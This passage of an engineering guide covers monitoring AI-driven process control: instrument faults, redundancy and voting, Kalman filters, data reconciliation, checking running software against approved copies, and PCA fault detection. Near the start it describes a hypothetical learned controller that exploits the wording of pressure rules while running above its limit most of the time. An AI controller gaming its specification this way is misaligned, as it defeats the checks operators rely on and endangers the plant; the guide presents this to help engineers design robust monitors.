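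Engineers can also copy a limit from a mode or unit where it was right to one where it isn't. Suppose the column normally uses 10 tonnes of steam an hour at full feed, with a limit of 11. At 70% of full feed it should need about 7 tonnes, so it could use 50% more than it should without crossing the limit. If a limit is too tight for start-up, its alarm is active so often that it stops working as a warning, as at Texas City. Copying a response can be worse than copying a limit. High pressure in the example column stops the feed, but the first high-pressure trip in the simulated reactor upstream keeps the feed flowing, because the reaction absorbs heat and the feed helps to hold the temperature down.

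Finally, a plant can stay within its numerical limits without achieving what they were meant to achieve. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this problem with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They warn that a specification may have to be very accurate to withstand an AI that is good at optimising. For example, a learned controller could make the column's pressure rise steadily from 1.11 to 1.25 bar over five minutes, fall back over the next five, and repeat. The pressure would never reach 1.35 bar, it would rise by only 0.028 bar a minute, and each excursion above 1.12 bar would end within ten minutes. The column would satisfy all three pressure rules while spending about 93% of its time above its operating limit.

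Requiring the pressure to return below 1.12 bar and stay there for half an hour would rule out this pattern, but the controller might then learn a different one. Engineers can also leave some rules out of the controller's training objective. Training then does not reward the controller for exploiting the exact wording of those rules, so they remain a more independent test of whether the column is running as its designers intended.

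## Checking that the readings are true and the software is unaltered

A rule such as "the pressure is always below 1.35 bar" tests the pressure transmitter's reading. If the transmitter reads low, the rule can appear to hold while the column is over the limit. The monitor therefore has to check its readings before it applies any other rule. It also has to check that the control software, the limits and the AI model are still the ones that engineers approved.

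### How instruments fail

Instruments in very different industries fail in the same few ways. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier surveys which found that the type of fault depends on how a sensor works, not on what it is used for. So the definitions of bias, drift and freezing in *Development of FDD-ON* (2026), a vocabulary of faults in building ventilation, apply equally well to a distillation column.

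| Fault | Effect on the reading | Simple test |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | It differs from the true value by a constant amount | Compare it with a second instrument or a known reference |
| Drift | It moves slowly away from the true value | Plot its difference from a second instrument over weeks |
| Frozen value | It stays constant while the true value changes | Look for less variation than the instrument's normal noise |
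| Noise | It scatters more than usual | Compare its recent standard deviation with the normal one |
| Blocked connection | It responds late, weakly or not at all | Look for falling noise and a slow response to known changes |

The last fault affects the many pressure transmitters that connect to the process through a thin tube called an impulse line. Dirt or ice can plug the tube and trap the old pressure inside, so a working transmitter accurately measures the trapped pressure instead of the current process pressure.

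A test for frozen values must allow for how much each reading normally varies. *Tureis* (2026), a study of faulty sensors in smart homes, defines this fault as a reading that stays constant for longer than expected. If the column's pressure reading normally wanders by 0.002 bar, twenty identical readings in a row are suspicious, but the level in a storage tank that nobody is filling should stay constant all night. The test must also use the raw signal, because many plant databases store a new value only when it differs enough from the last one, which makes healthy instruments look frozen.

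A frozen gauge contributed to the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, on December 11, 2005. According to *Buncefield*, the official report by the British regulators (the COMAH Competent Authority), a tank was filling with petrol when its level reading stopped rising at 3:05 a.m. The gauge's three alarms could not sound because the reading stayed below the levels that would trigger them. An independent high-level switch, which should have stopped the flow, was also not working, and by 5:37 petrol was spilling from the roof. The explosion and fire injured more than 40 people.

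Petrol had been entering at 550 cubic metres an hour, according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006). The tank held 6,000 cubic metres, so the level should have risen by about 1.5% of capacity every ten minutes. A program that compared the flow with the level could have raised an alarm within 20 minutes, leaving more than two hours to act. Depot staff already did a version of this calculation by hand. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) reports that they did not trust the gauges, so they set an alarm clock based on the free space and the filling rate. They did this only for the one filling line over which they had some control.

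Automatic control can hide a sensor's bias. If the column's pressure transmitter reads 0.05 bar too low, the controller raises the true pressure and the reading soon returns to 1.00 bar. The only signs of the fault are then a changed valve position and slightly higher temperatures. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) points to the same effect in ventilation systems, where a control loop can mask the signs of a biased sensor or move them elsewhere. A test on a single reading cannot find this error, so the monitor must compare the reading with something else.

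### Voting, and why identical sensors fail together

The obvious way to check a reading is to compare it with one from a second sensor of the same quantity. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. With a third sensor, the plant can use two-out-of-three voting, in which the trip acts when at least two readings cross the limit. If the column's pressure transmitters read 1.37, 1.36 and 1.02 bar, the trip acts even though the third is stuck low. If they read 1.40, 1.01 and 1.02 bar, the column keeps running, and the monitor reports the first transmitter as suspect. Ordinary controllers can similarly use the middle of the three values.

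If failures are independent, voting helps a great deal. Suppose each transmitter has a 1% chance of being stuck low at the moment the trip needs it. The vote fails only if two or more are stuck:

$$3q^2(1-q)+q^3 = 3(0.01)^2(0.99)+(0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003$$

The chance of failure falls from 1% to 0.03%, a factor of more than 30.

Redundant transmitters share a maker, a location, a fluid and often the technician who calibrates them, so one cause can disable several. Reliability engineers describe this with the beta factor. Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke (2021), in *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment*, define it as the fraction of one component's failures in which a common cause also disables the other component of a redundant pair.

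Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, estimated beta factors from some 12,000 maintenance notifications at six oil and gas installations. For process transmitters they suggested 15%, where the standard Norwegian handbook had used 6%. Applied to the example, 15% of the 1% gives a 0.15% chance that a common cause defeats the vote. Independent failures add about 0.02%. Voting then makes a failure about six times less likely, instead of 30 times. (This leaves out a further factor that the handbook applies to two-out-of-three voting.)

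The individual cases are more useful to a monitor's designer than the average, which varied widely between installations. In one case, technicians found clogged tubing on three neighbouring pressure transmitters, two in tests on the same day and the third in a test two or three weeks earlier. In another, somebody had set the measuring range of three transmitters the wrong way round. Five more were calibrated incorrectly, partly because the measuring principle was unclear. Many level transmitter failures came from drift as the density of the liquid changed, which would affect every transmitter that relies on the same density.

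If three transmitters have the same error, a vote among them produces a wrong value, and the monitor that compares them finds no disagreement. This is less likely if the transmitters use different measuring principles, have separate connections to the vessel, and are calibrated on different days by different people. Comparing their readings with a quantity that the cause of the error cannot affect also reduces the risk.

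### Predicting one reading from others

Physical laws link a plant's measurements, so software can use the readings of some instruments to calculate what another should read. Engineers call this analytical redundancy. The difference between the measured and calculated values is the residual. If it is too large to be ordinary noise, a reading is wrong or the process has changed. The flow balance that was missing at Texas City is the simplest example, since it predicts the change in level from flow in minus flow out.

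A prediction made only from flows soon goes wrong, since an error of 1 kmol/h adds up to 24 kmol in a day. An observer avoids this by running a model alongside the plant and repeatedly correcting it with the measurement. The best-known observer is the Kalman filter. For the contents of the column's reboiler, it first predicts and then corrects:

$$M_{\text{pred}} = M_{\text{old}} + \Delta t\,(F_{\text{in}}-F_{\text{out}})$$

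$$M_{\text{new}} = M_{\text{pred}} + K\,(y-M_{\text{pred}}), \qquad K=\frac{P}{P+R}$$

Here $y$ is the level reading converted to kmol, $P$ is the variance of the prediction and $R$ is the variance of the reading. The gain $K$ is therefore close to 1 when the instrument is much more reliable than the prediction and close to 0 when it is much less reliable. The residual is $y-M_{\text{pred}}$, and the monitor raises an alarm when its square, divided by $P+R$, exceeds 3.84, which ordinary noise causes 5% of the time.

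The gain can determine whether the filter detects a fault. Suppose the bottoms valve sticks shut and the level transmitter freezes at 30 kmol in the same minute. The bottoms meter reads zero, so the filter predicts a rise of 0.45 kmol a minute. With $R=1$ and a gain of 0.5, each correction moves the estimate halfway back to the frozen reading. The residual never exceeds 0.9 kmol, the test value never exceeds 0.4, and no alarm sounds. With a gain of 0.1, the test value passes 3.84 after six minutes, which is 42 minutes before the contents reach the high-level trip. Both results ignore noise. If a filter gives too much weight to an instrument's readings, its estimates will reproduce the instrument's errors, so a filter tuned to give smooth estimates for control may be poor at finding faults.

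Where no simple equation exists, plants often use a soft sensor, a model that estimates a quantity from other readings. One for the column might estimate the distillate's purity from temperatures, pressure and flows. Many soft sensors are now learned from data, and they depend on the same fallible instruments. Brandt and colleagues tested nine learned models on nine sets of data, including a simulated chemical plant, and corrupted one input at a time. Under at least one fault, every model did worse than a predictor that always gives the average.

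The results for the chemical plant were better on average, and the error of six of the nine models rose by no more than about 1%. But that average covers 33 inputs, and an estimate may depend heavily on only a few of them. Each model still had at least one fault that made it no better than the average-value predictor.

Brandt and colleagues also found a fairly simple remedy. They trained one model with randomly missing inputs, then assumed that a reliable detector had found the faulty sensor and replaced its reading with the average. The model's error was then only about 3% above normal. Most of the benefit thus depends on checking the inputs before the soft sensor uses them. A plant that substitutes a calculated value for a failed reading should also label it as calculated, because it can't serve as an independent check on the readings used to calculate it.

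### Reconciling the column's flows

Data reconciliation applies the same idea to many measurements at once. It looks for the smallest set of corrections that makes all the readings satisfy the balances, and it corrects the less accurate instruments more. Let $y$ be the list of readings, $\Sigma$ the matrix of their error variances, and $A$ a matrix in which each row is one balance. Narasimhan and Bhatt (2015), in *Deconstructing Principal Component Analysis Using a Data Reconciliation Perspective*, give the solution for a plant in steady state:

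$$\hat{x} = y - \Sigma A^{T}\left(A\Sigma A^{T}\right)^{-1}Ay$$

Suppose the column's meters read 100 kmol/h for the feed, 73 for the distillate and 21 for the bottoms, each with a standard deviation of 1. There is one balance, feed minus distillate minus bottoms equals zero, so $A$ is the row $(1,-1,-1)$. The imbalance $Ay$ is 6. Its variance, $A\Sigma A^T$, is the sum of the three meters' variances, which is 3. The test divides the square of the imbalance by its variance:

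$$\frac{6^2}{3} = 12$$

If the meters had only random errors, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 in 5% of tests, so a value of 12 is strong evidence of something other than random error. The formula then divides the imbalance equally among the three flows, because the meters are equally accurate. It lowers the feed by 2 to 98 and raises the other two flows by 2 each, to 75 and 23.

These numbers balance, but they may all be wrong. If the true flows are still 100, 73 and 27, one meter was off by 6, and reconciliation has made two correct readings wrong while removing only a third of the error in the bad one. The method assumes that errors are random and average zero. When that holds, it works well. In Narasimhan and Bhatt's simulated network of six flows and four balances, it reduced the meters' errors by 28% to 61%. The test for a large error should therefore come first, and nobody should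 use the reconciled values until the column passes it.

A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more small imbalances. If the monitor tested new readings every minute, a 5% threshold would produce about 72 false alarms a day. A threshold of 10.83, which properly working meters exceed once in a thousand tests, would produce one or two. The value of 12 would still exceed it, but the smallest imbalance that triggers an alarm would rise from 3.4 to 5.7 kmol/h.

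The single balance cannot show which meter is wrong. A true feed of 94, a true distillate of 79 or a true bottoms flow of 27 would each close it, and statistical tests on the individual corrections give all three meters the same score. A second balance can separate them. Suppose analysers show that the feed is 70.7% acetone, the distillate 95% and the bottoms 5%. (These purities are invented, and the calculation treats them as exact.) The acetone must balance as well:

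| Meter assumed wrong | Flow that closes the total balance (kmol/h) | Acetone in minus acetone out (kmol/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Feed | 94 | −3.9 |
| Distillate | 79 | −5.4 |
| Bottoms | 27 | 0.0 |

Only a correction to the bottoms flow closes both balances. The meter could still be right if 6 kmol/h of liquid is leaking from the base or collecting in the reboiler. The reboiler level would show liquid collecting there, provided its transmitter works. A second meter on the bottoms line would help distinguish a leak from a meter error. If it reads 27 kmol/h, the original meter is probably wrong. If it also reads 21 kmol/h, someone should look for a leak.

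Sjulstad, Monteiro and Grimstad (2024), in *Flow Fusion*, encountered this difficulty in a Norwegian oil field where each well had one physical flow meter and two virtual ones, which calculate the flow from other data. In spring 2021 one virtual meter repeatedly estimated no flow from a well that was producing. The test pointed to the right well but also flagged its other meters, because the false value had pulled the reconciled flow towards zero. Identifying the faulty meter required extra logic that took into account that the well was open. Sjulstad and colleagues work for the company that supplies the system, but they acknowledge that their test often raises false alarms.

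Some readings cannot be checked by any balance. When Narasimhan and Bhatt kept only three of their six meters, reconciliation no longer improved one of the three. If the column lost its distillate meter, software could calculate that flow as feed minus bottoms, but any error in the other two meters would carry over into the result unnoticed. Engineers can work out in advance which readings have no check, and an extra instrument is most useful there.

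### Comparing the running software with the approved copy

Correct readings are of little use if somebody has changed the limit the monitor compares them with. Plants change their software constantly, mostly for good reasons, but a technician may forget to restore a temporary setting, or a supplier's update may alter more than intended. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, also warns that people can manipulate AI data, models and software to bypass safety measures. It advises operators to keep an inventory of AI components, log their inputs and outputs, and maintain a known good state they can return to.

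The check starts from an approved copy of all the software and settings that affect the plant's behaviour. These include the control logic, tuning values, alarm and trip limits, the ranges within which the AI may act, the AI model and any written instructions it receives. At set intervals, a separate program reads the same items from the running equipment and compares them with the approved copy. For large files, it compares hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single number in a model produces a different hash, so the program doesn't have to compare millions of numbers one by one.

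An invented record for the column might look like this:

| Item | Approved | Running | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-pressure trip | 1.35 bar, active | 1.35 bar, active | Match |
| Highest permitted pressure setpoint | 1.12 bar | 1.20 bar | No approval found |
| Pressure controller, $K_p$ | −4.5 | −4.5 | Match |
| AI model | Version 7 | Version 8 | Approved, but the reference copy is out of date |

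The second line needs an immediate response, and the fourth needs only a correction to the records. The program should still record both, with the time and the account that made the change, because people soon stop reading a list full of unexplained differences. CISA recommends giving the AI its own identity in the logs so that investigators can tell its actions from those of people and other machines.

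The program must read the settings from the controller itself, since the copy on an engineer's computer may not be the one that is running. It should also check the instruments' settings. This comparison would have detected the three transmitters with reversed ranges in Hauge and colleagues' study, and a flow transmitter that somebody had left in test mode. But it would have missed a reversed range that was also in the approved copy, because it shows only that the plant is running what people approved.

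This scheme works poorly for two kinds of AI. A controller that keeps learning while it runs changes its own parameters, so it soon differs from any approved copy. The simplest solution is to turn off learning in service and require approval for each retrained version. The second kind is a model that runs on a supplier's computers, where the plant cannot calculate its hash. Operators can record the version that the supplier reports and regularly send the model a fixed set of test cases, but language models often answer the same question differently, so a different answer does not prove that the model has changed. Running the model on site would remove most of this difficulty, and CISA suggests asking suppliers whether their systems can do so.

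### Defences against false data

People with access to a plant's systems can also falsify its readings. This can mislead an AI just as a failed sensor can, because data is the AI's only source of information about the plant. Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, argues from long experience in process automation that false or outdated data can lead an AI to logical but unsafe decisions, which securing the model does not prevent.

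Independent measurements are the most direct defence. The SIS has its own transmitters, which the monitor can compare with those of the BPCS, and gauges mounted on the equipment give readings that do not pass through the control system. Hauge and colleagues describe two pressure transmitters whose faults were found by chance, when somebody noticed that the control room showed lower values than the gauges on site. A plant could make that comparison on regular rounds. CISA recommends training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and their own senses.

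Physical consistency checks can catch both accidental and deliberate errors. To pass, a false bottoms flow reading has to agree with the feed, the distillate, the level and the acetone balance. Similarly, the heat removed by the cooling water has to agree with the amount of vapour condensed. The more of these relationships the monitor tests, the fewer false readings can pass.

Separate networks limit what any one fault or intruder can reach. CISA prefers that the plant send data out to the AI, with no standing connection back in, and that transfers be one-way where data must cross into business networks. This suits software that only gives advice. An AI that changes setpoints needs a connection into the plant, so engineers have to restrict that connection to the few commands the AI may give. Koelemij would keep shutdown logic, trip settings and safety bypasses entirely out of the AI's reach.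 This is sensible even if nobody attacks the plant, because a faulty AI could otherwise disable the safeguards against its own errors.

The monitor needs the same separation. If it takes its readings from the same database as the AI, both will use any outdated or false value in it, and the monitor will approve decisions based on that value. At least some of the monitor's readings should reach it by another route.

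## Detecting faults in the process and its equipment

A process can go wrong even when all its readings are accurate. An ordinary alarm checks a single measurement, so it misses a fault that leaves every measurement in its usual range but changes how the measurements relate to one another. In the example column, more steam makes more vapour, and the pressure controller then opens the cooling-water valve further to condense it. A valve opening of 66% is normal when the steam flow is high, but at an average steam flow it suggests that the condenser is losing capacity. Neither a limit on the valve opening nor a limit on the steam flow can distinguish these cases.

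An engineer could write a rule for this pair of measurements, but a monitor with 42 inputs has 861 pairs, and some relations involve three or more inputs. Principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that process engineers have used for monitoring since the 1990s, estimates the usual relations from records of normal operation.

### How principal component analysis works

The records used to train the monitor should cover every condition that counts as normal, such as reduced throughput and warm cooling water, because the monitor will treat anything else as abnormal. They should contain no faults, because the monitor would learn to treat those faults as normal.

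The software first puts all the variables on one scale by subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose the column's steam flow averages 10 tonnes an hour with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the cooling-water valve averages 60% open with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points (both standard deviations are invented). A flow of 10.2 tonnes an hour and an opening of 64% both become +1. Without this step, the result would depend on whether somebody recorded the steam in tonnes or kilograms.

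PCA then finds the directions in which the scaled data vary most. Each direction, or component, is a weighted combination of the variables. If steam flow and valve opening have a correlation of 0.9, the component in which they rise and fall together accounts for 95% of the variance, and the component in which they move in opposite directions accounts for the other 5%. The engineer keeps the components that explain most of the variance, here only the first.

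For each new set of scaled readings $z$, the monitor calculates two statistics, $T^2$ and $Q$:

$$t = zP, \qquad T^2 = t\,\Lambda^{-1}t^{T}, \qquad Q = \lVert z - tP^{T}\rVert^2$$

The columns of $P$ are the retained components, $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of their variances in the normal data, and $t$ is the position of the new readings along each component. $T^2$ is large when the readings follow the familiar pattern but lie unusually far from the average. $Q$ is large when they break the pattern, because $tP^T$ is the closest set of readings that fits it. With $z_s$ for the scaled steam flow and $z_v$ for the scaled valve opening, the formulas for the column become:

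$$T^2 = \frac{(z_s+z_v)^2}{3.8}, \qquad Q=\frac{(z_s-z_v)^2}{2}$$

If the normal data follow a bell curve, 99% of them give a $T^2$ below 6.63 and 99% give a $Q$ below 0.66, so these values serve as thresholds.

| Steam (t/h) | Valve opening | $T^2$ (limit 6.63) | $Q$ (limit 0.66) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | 64% | 1.05 | 0 | Ordinary variation |
| 10.55 | 71% | 7.96 | 0 | Unusually high load, familiar pattern |
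| 10.0 | 66% | 0.59 | 1.13 | Valve too far open for the load |

Every reading in the table is within three standard deviations of its mean, so single-variable limits set at that common threshold would raise no alarm. A high $T^2$ may only mean that somebody has asked for more production, while a high $Q$ more often indicates a fault in an instrument or piece of equipment.

To find the cause, engineers compare how much each variable contributes to the statistic, usually in a bar chart called a contribution plot. A variable's contribution to $Q$ is the square of the difference between its reading and the value that fits the pattern. In the last row of the table, the closest fit puts both variables at +0.75, so the steam reading is 0.75 below the fit and the valve reading is 0.75 above it. Their contributions are equal, so engineers cannot tell from the plot whether the condenser is fouling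 or the steam meter is reading low. If the monitor also included the feed flow, and that flow was at its average and equally correlated with the other two variables, the valve would account for two-thirds of $Q$.

Even a clear contribution plot shows where a fault's symptoms are, which may be some distance from its cause. In *Process monitoring using causal map and multivariate statistics*, Chiang and Braatz regard this as an inherent limitation of methods that use only data. They recognise that such methods detect faults well, but add a causal map, a diagram of which variables influence which, to help identify the faults.

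### The monitor in OperAItor

Vyas and Mercangöz built a PCA monitor for their simulated plant. Its 42 inputs are 34 process measurements and the outputs of the eight controllers. They fitted it to 3,040 samples of normal operation, taken every 30 seconds over about 25 hours of running. These samples included disturbances and steady operation at 70% and 85% of full throughput. The monitor retains 23 components, which account for 95.6% of the variance.

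The threshold for each statistic is the larger of two 99th percentiles, one derived from theory and the other from the training data. For $Q$ the two are close, at 4.78 and 5.07. For $T^2$ the theoretical limit is 42.1 and the one from the data is 67.9, because data from a plant subject to disturbances are not normally distributed. The higher limit prevents many false alarms, but it also lets larger deviations go undetected. The monitor confirms a fault when either statistic exceeds its threshold in three consecutive samples.

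They tested it on four faults. The table lists the detection delays next to the times at which the plant tripped in separate runs, where the same faults persisted and nobody intervened.

| Fault | Confirmed after (min) | Trip after (min) | Time left (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux pump stops | 2.0 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| Condenser loses most of its cooling | 1.5 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Hydrogen vent gradually loses capacity | 8.5 | 167.8 | 159.3 |
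| Reactor pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar low | 1.0 | 187.5 | 186.5 |

Neither statistic crossed its threshold before the fault in any of these tests. The reflux pump, which returns condensed liquid to the top of the column, is the difficult case because less than five minutes remained to start the standby pump, even though the monitor detected the fault quickly. The vent fault took longest to detect because the vent lost its capacity over ten minutes, but it left plenty of time to respond.

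The sensor fault shows how the two statistics complement each other. $Q$ rose almost at once because the false reading no longer agreed with the other readings. $T^2$ responded strongly only at about minute 47 of the test, roughly half an hour after the fault began, after the controller's reaction to the false reading had disturbed the plant itself.

Diagnosis was less reliable than detection. Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 scenarios, some with several faults at once, and had three methods rank the likely causes when a fault was first confirmed. A fixed set of rules ranked a true fault first in 14 scenarios. Given the same evidence, the language models GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini did so in 15 and 18, respectively. All three methods ranked a true fault in the top three every time. Most mistakes involved faults with similar early symptoms, such as a restricted vent and a biased pressure sensor. Operators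 should therefore see several possible causes and a check that would distinguish them.

These results come from a favourable setting, since the same simulator produced the training and test data. A real plant's records of normal operation contain undiscovered faults, maintenance work and conditions that never recur.

### What a 1% threshold costs

On a healthy plant, about 1% of samples exceed a 99th-percentile threshold. At one sample every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, each statistic exceeds its limit about 29 times a day. Operators would soon ignore a monitor that raised an alarm every time, so an alarm requires three exceedances in a row. If samples were independent, the probability of this would be one in a million, and the monitor would raise about one false alarm a year for each statistic.

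But plant data are not independent, because a column that is slightly warm now will probably still be slightly warm in 30 seconds. Suppose that after one exceedance the chance of another is 50% instead of 1%. The 29 daily exceedances then arrive in about 14 runs averaging two samples, and a quarter of those runs last three samples or more. This produces between three and four false alarms a day, over a thousand times the number calculated for independent samples.

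Engineers can require more consecutive readings over the threshold before the monitor confirms a fault, though this delays confirmation. They can also include earlier samples among the inputs so that the model learns how readings normally follow one another. In either case, they should set the threshold by replaying weeks of normal records through the monitor and counting the false alarms, because a formula that assumes successive readings are independent will give the wrong threshold.

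Changes in operating conditions cause a related problem. In *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) point out that a single model of "normal" has to cover every condition the plant has operated in. Moderate faults then fall inside the model's boundary, and the monitor detects only extreme events. The researchers propose a separate, tighter model for each condition, with allowed paths between conditions, but have not yet tested this. Like the rules in a specification, a PCA model should apply only in the modes engineers fitted it for.

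### The Tennessee Eastman benchmark

Most research on these methods uses the same simulated plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, which Downs and Vogel published in 1993 and modelled on a real process at Eastman Chemical Company. It has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, with 41 measurements and 11 variables that the controllers adjust. The usual test runs last 48 hours, with a sample every three minutes, and the fault starts after eight hours of normal operation. The simulation includes 20 or 21 faults, depending on the version, among them step changes, random variation, a slow drift in the reaction and sticking valves.

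*Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) defines the two figures that researchers generally report. The detection rate is the percentage of faulty samples that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the percentage of normal samples that it flags. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) notes that conventional methods failed to detect some of the faults in the original 2000 study.

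Neural networks have improved on the conventional methods, though unevenly. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) compares eight of these networks. The simplest is an autoencoder, which compresses the readings and then reconstructs them. A large reconstruction error signals a fault, as a large $Q$ does. The best network also learns which variables influence which, starting from engineers' knowledge of the plant.

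| Fault | Simple autoencoder: detected / false alarms | Best network: detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1, step in feed ratio | 99.8% / 6.3% | 99.6% / 9.7% |
| 5, step in condenser cooling-water temperature | 37.4% / 3.8% | 99.9% / 7.1% |
| 10, random variation in temperature of feed C | 50.9% / 1.9% | 88.0% / 1.9% |
| 14, sticking reactor cooling valve | 100% / 6.3% | 99.9% / 3.2% |
| 3, step in temperature of feed D | 6.5% / 4.4% | 17.9% / 12.9% |
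| 9, random variation in temperature of feed D | 7.9% / 6.9% | 16.8% / 5.1% |
| 15, sticking condenser cooling valve | 9.1% / 3.8% | 21.9% / 4.5% |
| Average of all 21 | 68.6% / 4.8% | 82.2% / 5.9% |

False alarms matter as much as detections. For fault 3, the best network flagged 17.9% of the faulty samples but also 12.9% of the normal ones, so its alarms carried almost no information. With one sample every three minutes, an average false-alarm rate of 5.9% would mean 28 false exceedances a day.

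Faults 3, 9 and 15 are hard to detect with nearly every method, and many researchers leave them out. Faults 3 and 9 are probably hard to detect because no instrument measures the temperature of feed D. A monitor can detect them only through their effects on the rest of the plant, which are small and mostly removed by the temperature controllers. Fault 15 is a sticking valve, as is fault 14, which every network detected at least 98% of the time. Fault 14 is probably easier to detect because the reactor gives off heat and its controller depends on constant small movements of the cooling valve, so sticking soon disturbs the temperature. The valve in fault 15 may hardly need to move, in which case it can stick without any other variable changing.

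Better statistical methods cannot recover information that the instruments never recorded. A thermometer on feed D would show faults 3 and 9 directly, and a position sensor on the condenser valve would show fault 15. For a real plant, the most useful result of thirty years of work on the benchmark may be that detecting some faults requires additional sensors.

### Neural, pretrained and symbolic methods

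The benchmark does not show that a more complex model is a better monitor. Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, compared five methods on 17 faults, again without 3, 9 and 15. The best overall was a set of linear regressions, each of which predicts one variable from all the others. Fault 5 separated the methods most clearly:

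| Method | Accuracy on fault 5 |
|---|---|
| Linear regressions, one for each variable | 99.7% |
| Autoencoder | 65.7% |
| Limits on single variables | 41.0% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM), which models sequences | 28.6% |
| A form of PCA | 16.4% |

Accuracy also counts normal samples that a method correctly does not flag. If the fault is present for 40 of the 48 hours, a monitor that never raises an alarm scores 17%, so this PCA model did no better than that on fault 5. The controllers probably explain much of the difference between the PCA model and the regressions. They compensate for the warmer cooling water and bring most measurements back to normal, but the relation between the cooling flow and the other variables stays changed. A separate regression for the cooling flow tests that relation directly, whereas a single total over all variables can dilute the change. However, the regressions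 were only 65% to 70% accurate on five faults.

Data preparation can matter more than the choice of model. The graph network that Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested in their other study scored 0.515 on fault 4, a step change in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water. Their measure is the probability that the monitor gives a faulty sample a higher score than a normal one, so 0.5 is chance. The simple autoencoder in the study behind the earlier table detected 99.6% of the same fault. The graph network subtracts the average from each stretch of data before analysing it, which probably removed the lasting change it was supposed to find. Scores from different studies are also hard to compare because researchers use different sets of faults, divide the data differently and define their measures differently.

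Foundation models for time series, a newer approach, are large networks trained on many kinds of data in the hope that they will work on a new plant without further training. *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Uray, Messineo and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's TimesFM on 11 days of data from a water-treatment plant. A detector using the model's internal representations had an F1 score of 0.480, while a monitor based on PCA scored 0.833 on the same data. The F1 score balances missed faults against false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

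A simpler version, which raised an alarm when the model's forecast was wrong, scored close to zero. The forecast error jumped when a fault began and again when it ended. In between, the model's 100-sample window contained only faulty data, so the model adapted to them and predicted them well. Similarly, the Kalman filter in the reboiler example failed because its estimate followed the frozen level reading. A PCA model fitted once to normal data keeps the same reference however long the fault lasts.

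Wen and Chen (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, found the same on simulated aircraft engines and recordings of pumps. On the engines, a small network fitted to normal data scored 0.957, on the same scale where 0.5 is chance, and a foundation model 10,000 times larger scored 0.731. Both studies used the pretrained models without further training. Training them on a plant's own data might change the result, and Uray and colleagues cite another study in which a different foundation model did well. Uray and colleagues' own results suggest using such models to mark when something changed.

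Language models now also interpret the output of these detectors. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested seven recent language models, which had to choose among six classes from a numerical summary of Tennessee Eastman runs. They were right 64.7% of the time alone and 77.4% when they also saw the diagnosis of a small statistical model, but the statistical model alone was right 83.3% of the time. The main problem was that the language models often did not adopt the correct diagnosis when they saw it. This happened in 140 of the 295 cases where they were wrong on their own and the statistical model was right. An operator's screen should therefore show the detector's diagnosis unchanged, beside any explanation that a language model adds.

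It is also hard to tell why a neural network raised an alarm. Symbolic learning instead produces rules that a person can read. In *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning*, Amblard, Groll and colleagues (2026) applied it to the production of ethylene oxide, in which ethylene reacts with oxygen and releases heat. The gases are flammable, and if cooling fails, the reaction can speed up until nobody can stop it. Because no plant has published detailed data from such failures, the researchers ran 125 simulations of each one.

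They concentrated on six failures that no single instrument reveals, such as missing ethylene in the feed, a leak before the compressor and a cooling-water valve stuck closed. One learned rule diagnoses the leak when the measured flow has not changed but the gas entering the cooler is getting hotter, which an engineer can check against the physics. Another diagnoses the stuck valve when a temperature is between 165 and 166°C, which looks more like a peculiarity of the simulated runs than a law of the process. Because the rules are readable, an engineer can spot such a weakness before anyone relies on them.

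With the measurements a real plant would normally have, the rules scored 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, against 0.89 for the best of five conventional methods. When every simulated variable was available, methods based on decision trees scored 0.97 and the rules 0.94. The rules' score rose with the time since the failure, from 0.81 after two seconds to 0.92 after four and 0.98 after twenty. With ten types of failure instead of six, the score fell to 0.88. Amblard and colleagues assumed that only one failure happens at a time, and their process is much smaller than a plant.

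Methods that name a fault also need examples of it, which plants rarely have. In the comparison of five detectors, Ammar Khodja and colleagues also trained a network that identified 20 Tennessee Eastman faults with almost 99% accuracy, but the simulator had supplied hundreds of days of labelled failures. Detectors are also hard to transfer between plants. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) dropped a learned detector from a distillation project for lack of a satisfactory way to map one plant's variables to another's. A sensible approach is to start with PCA and a regression for each variable, both fitted to the plant's own normal data, and add a more complex model only if it catches faults that these miss.

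### Valves and control loops

Plant-wide statistics combine dozens of variables, so a small fault in one valve may not stand out. Every controller and AI acts through valves, which also justifies checking each valve separately.

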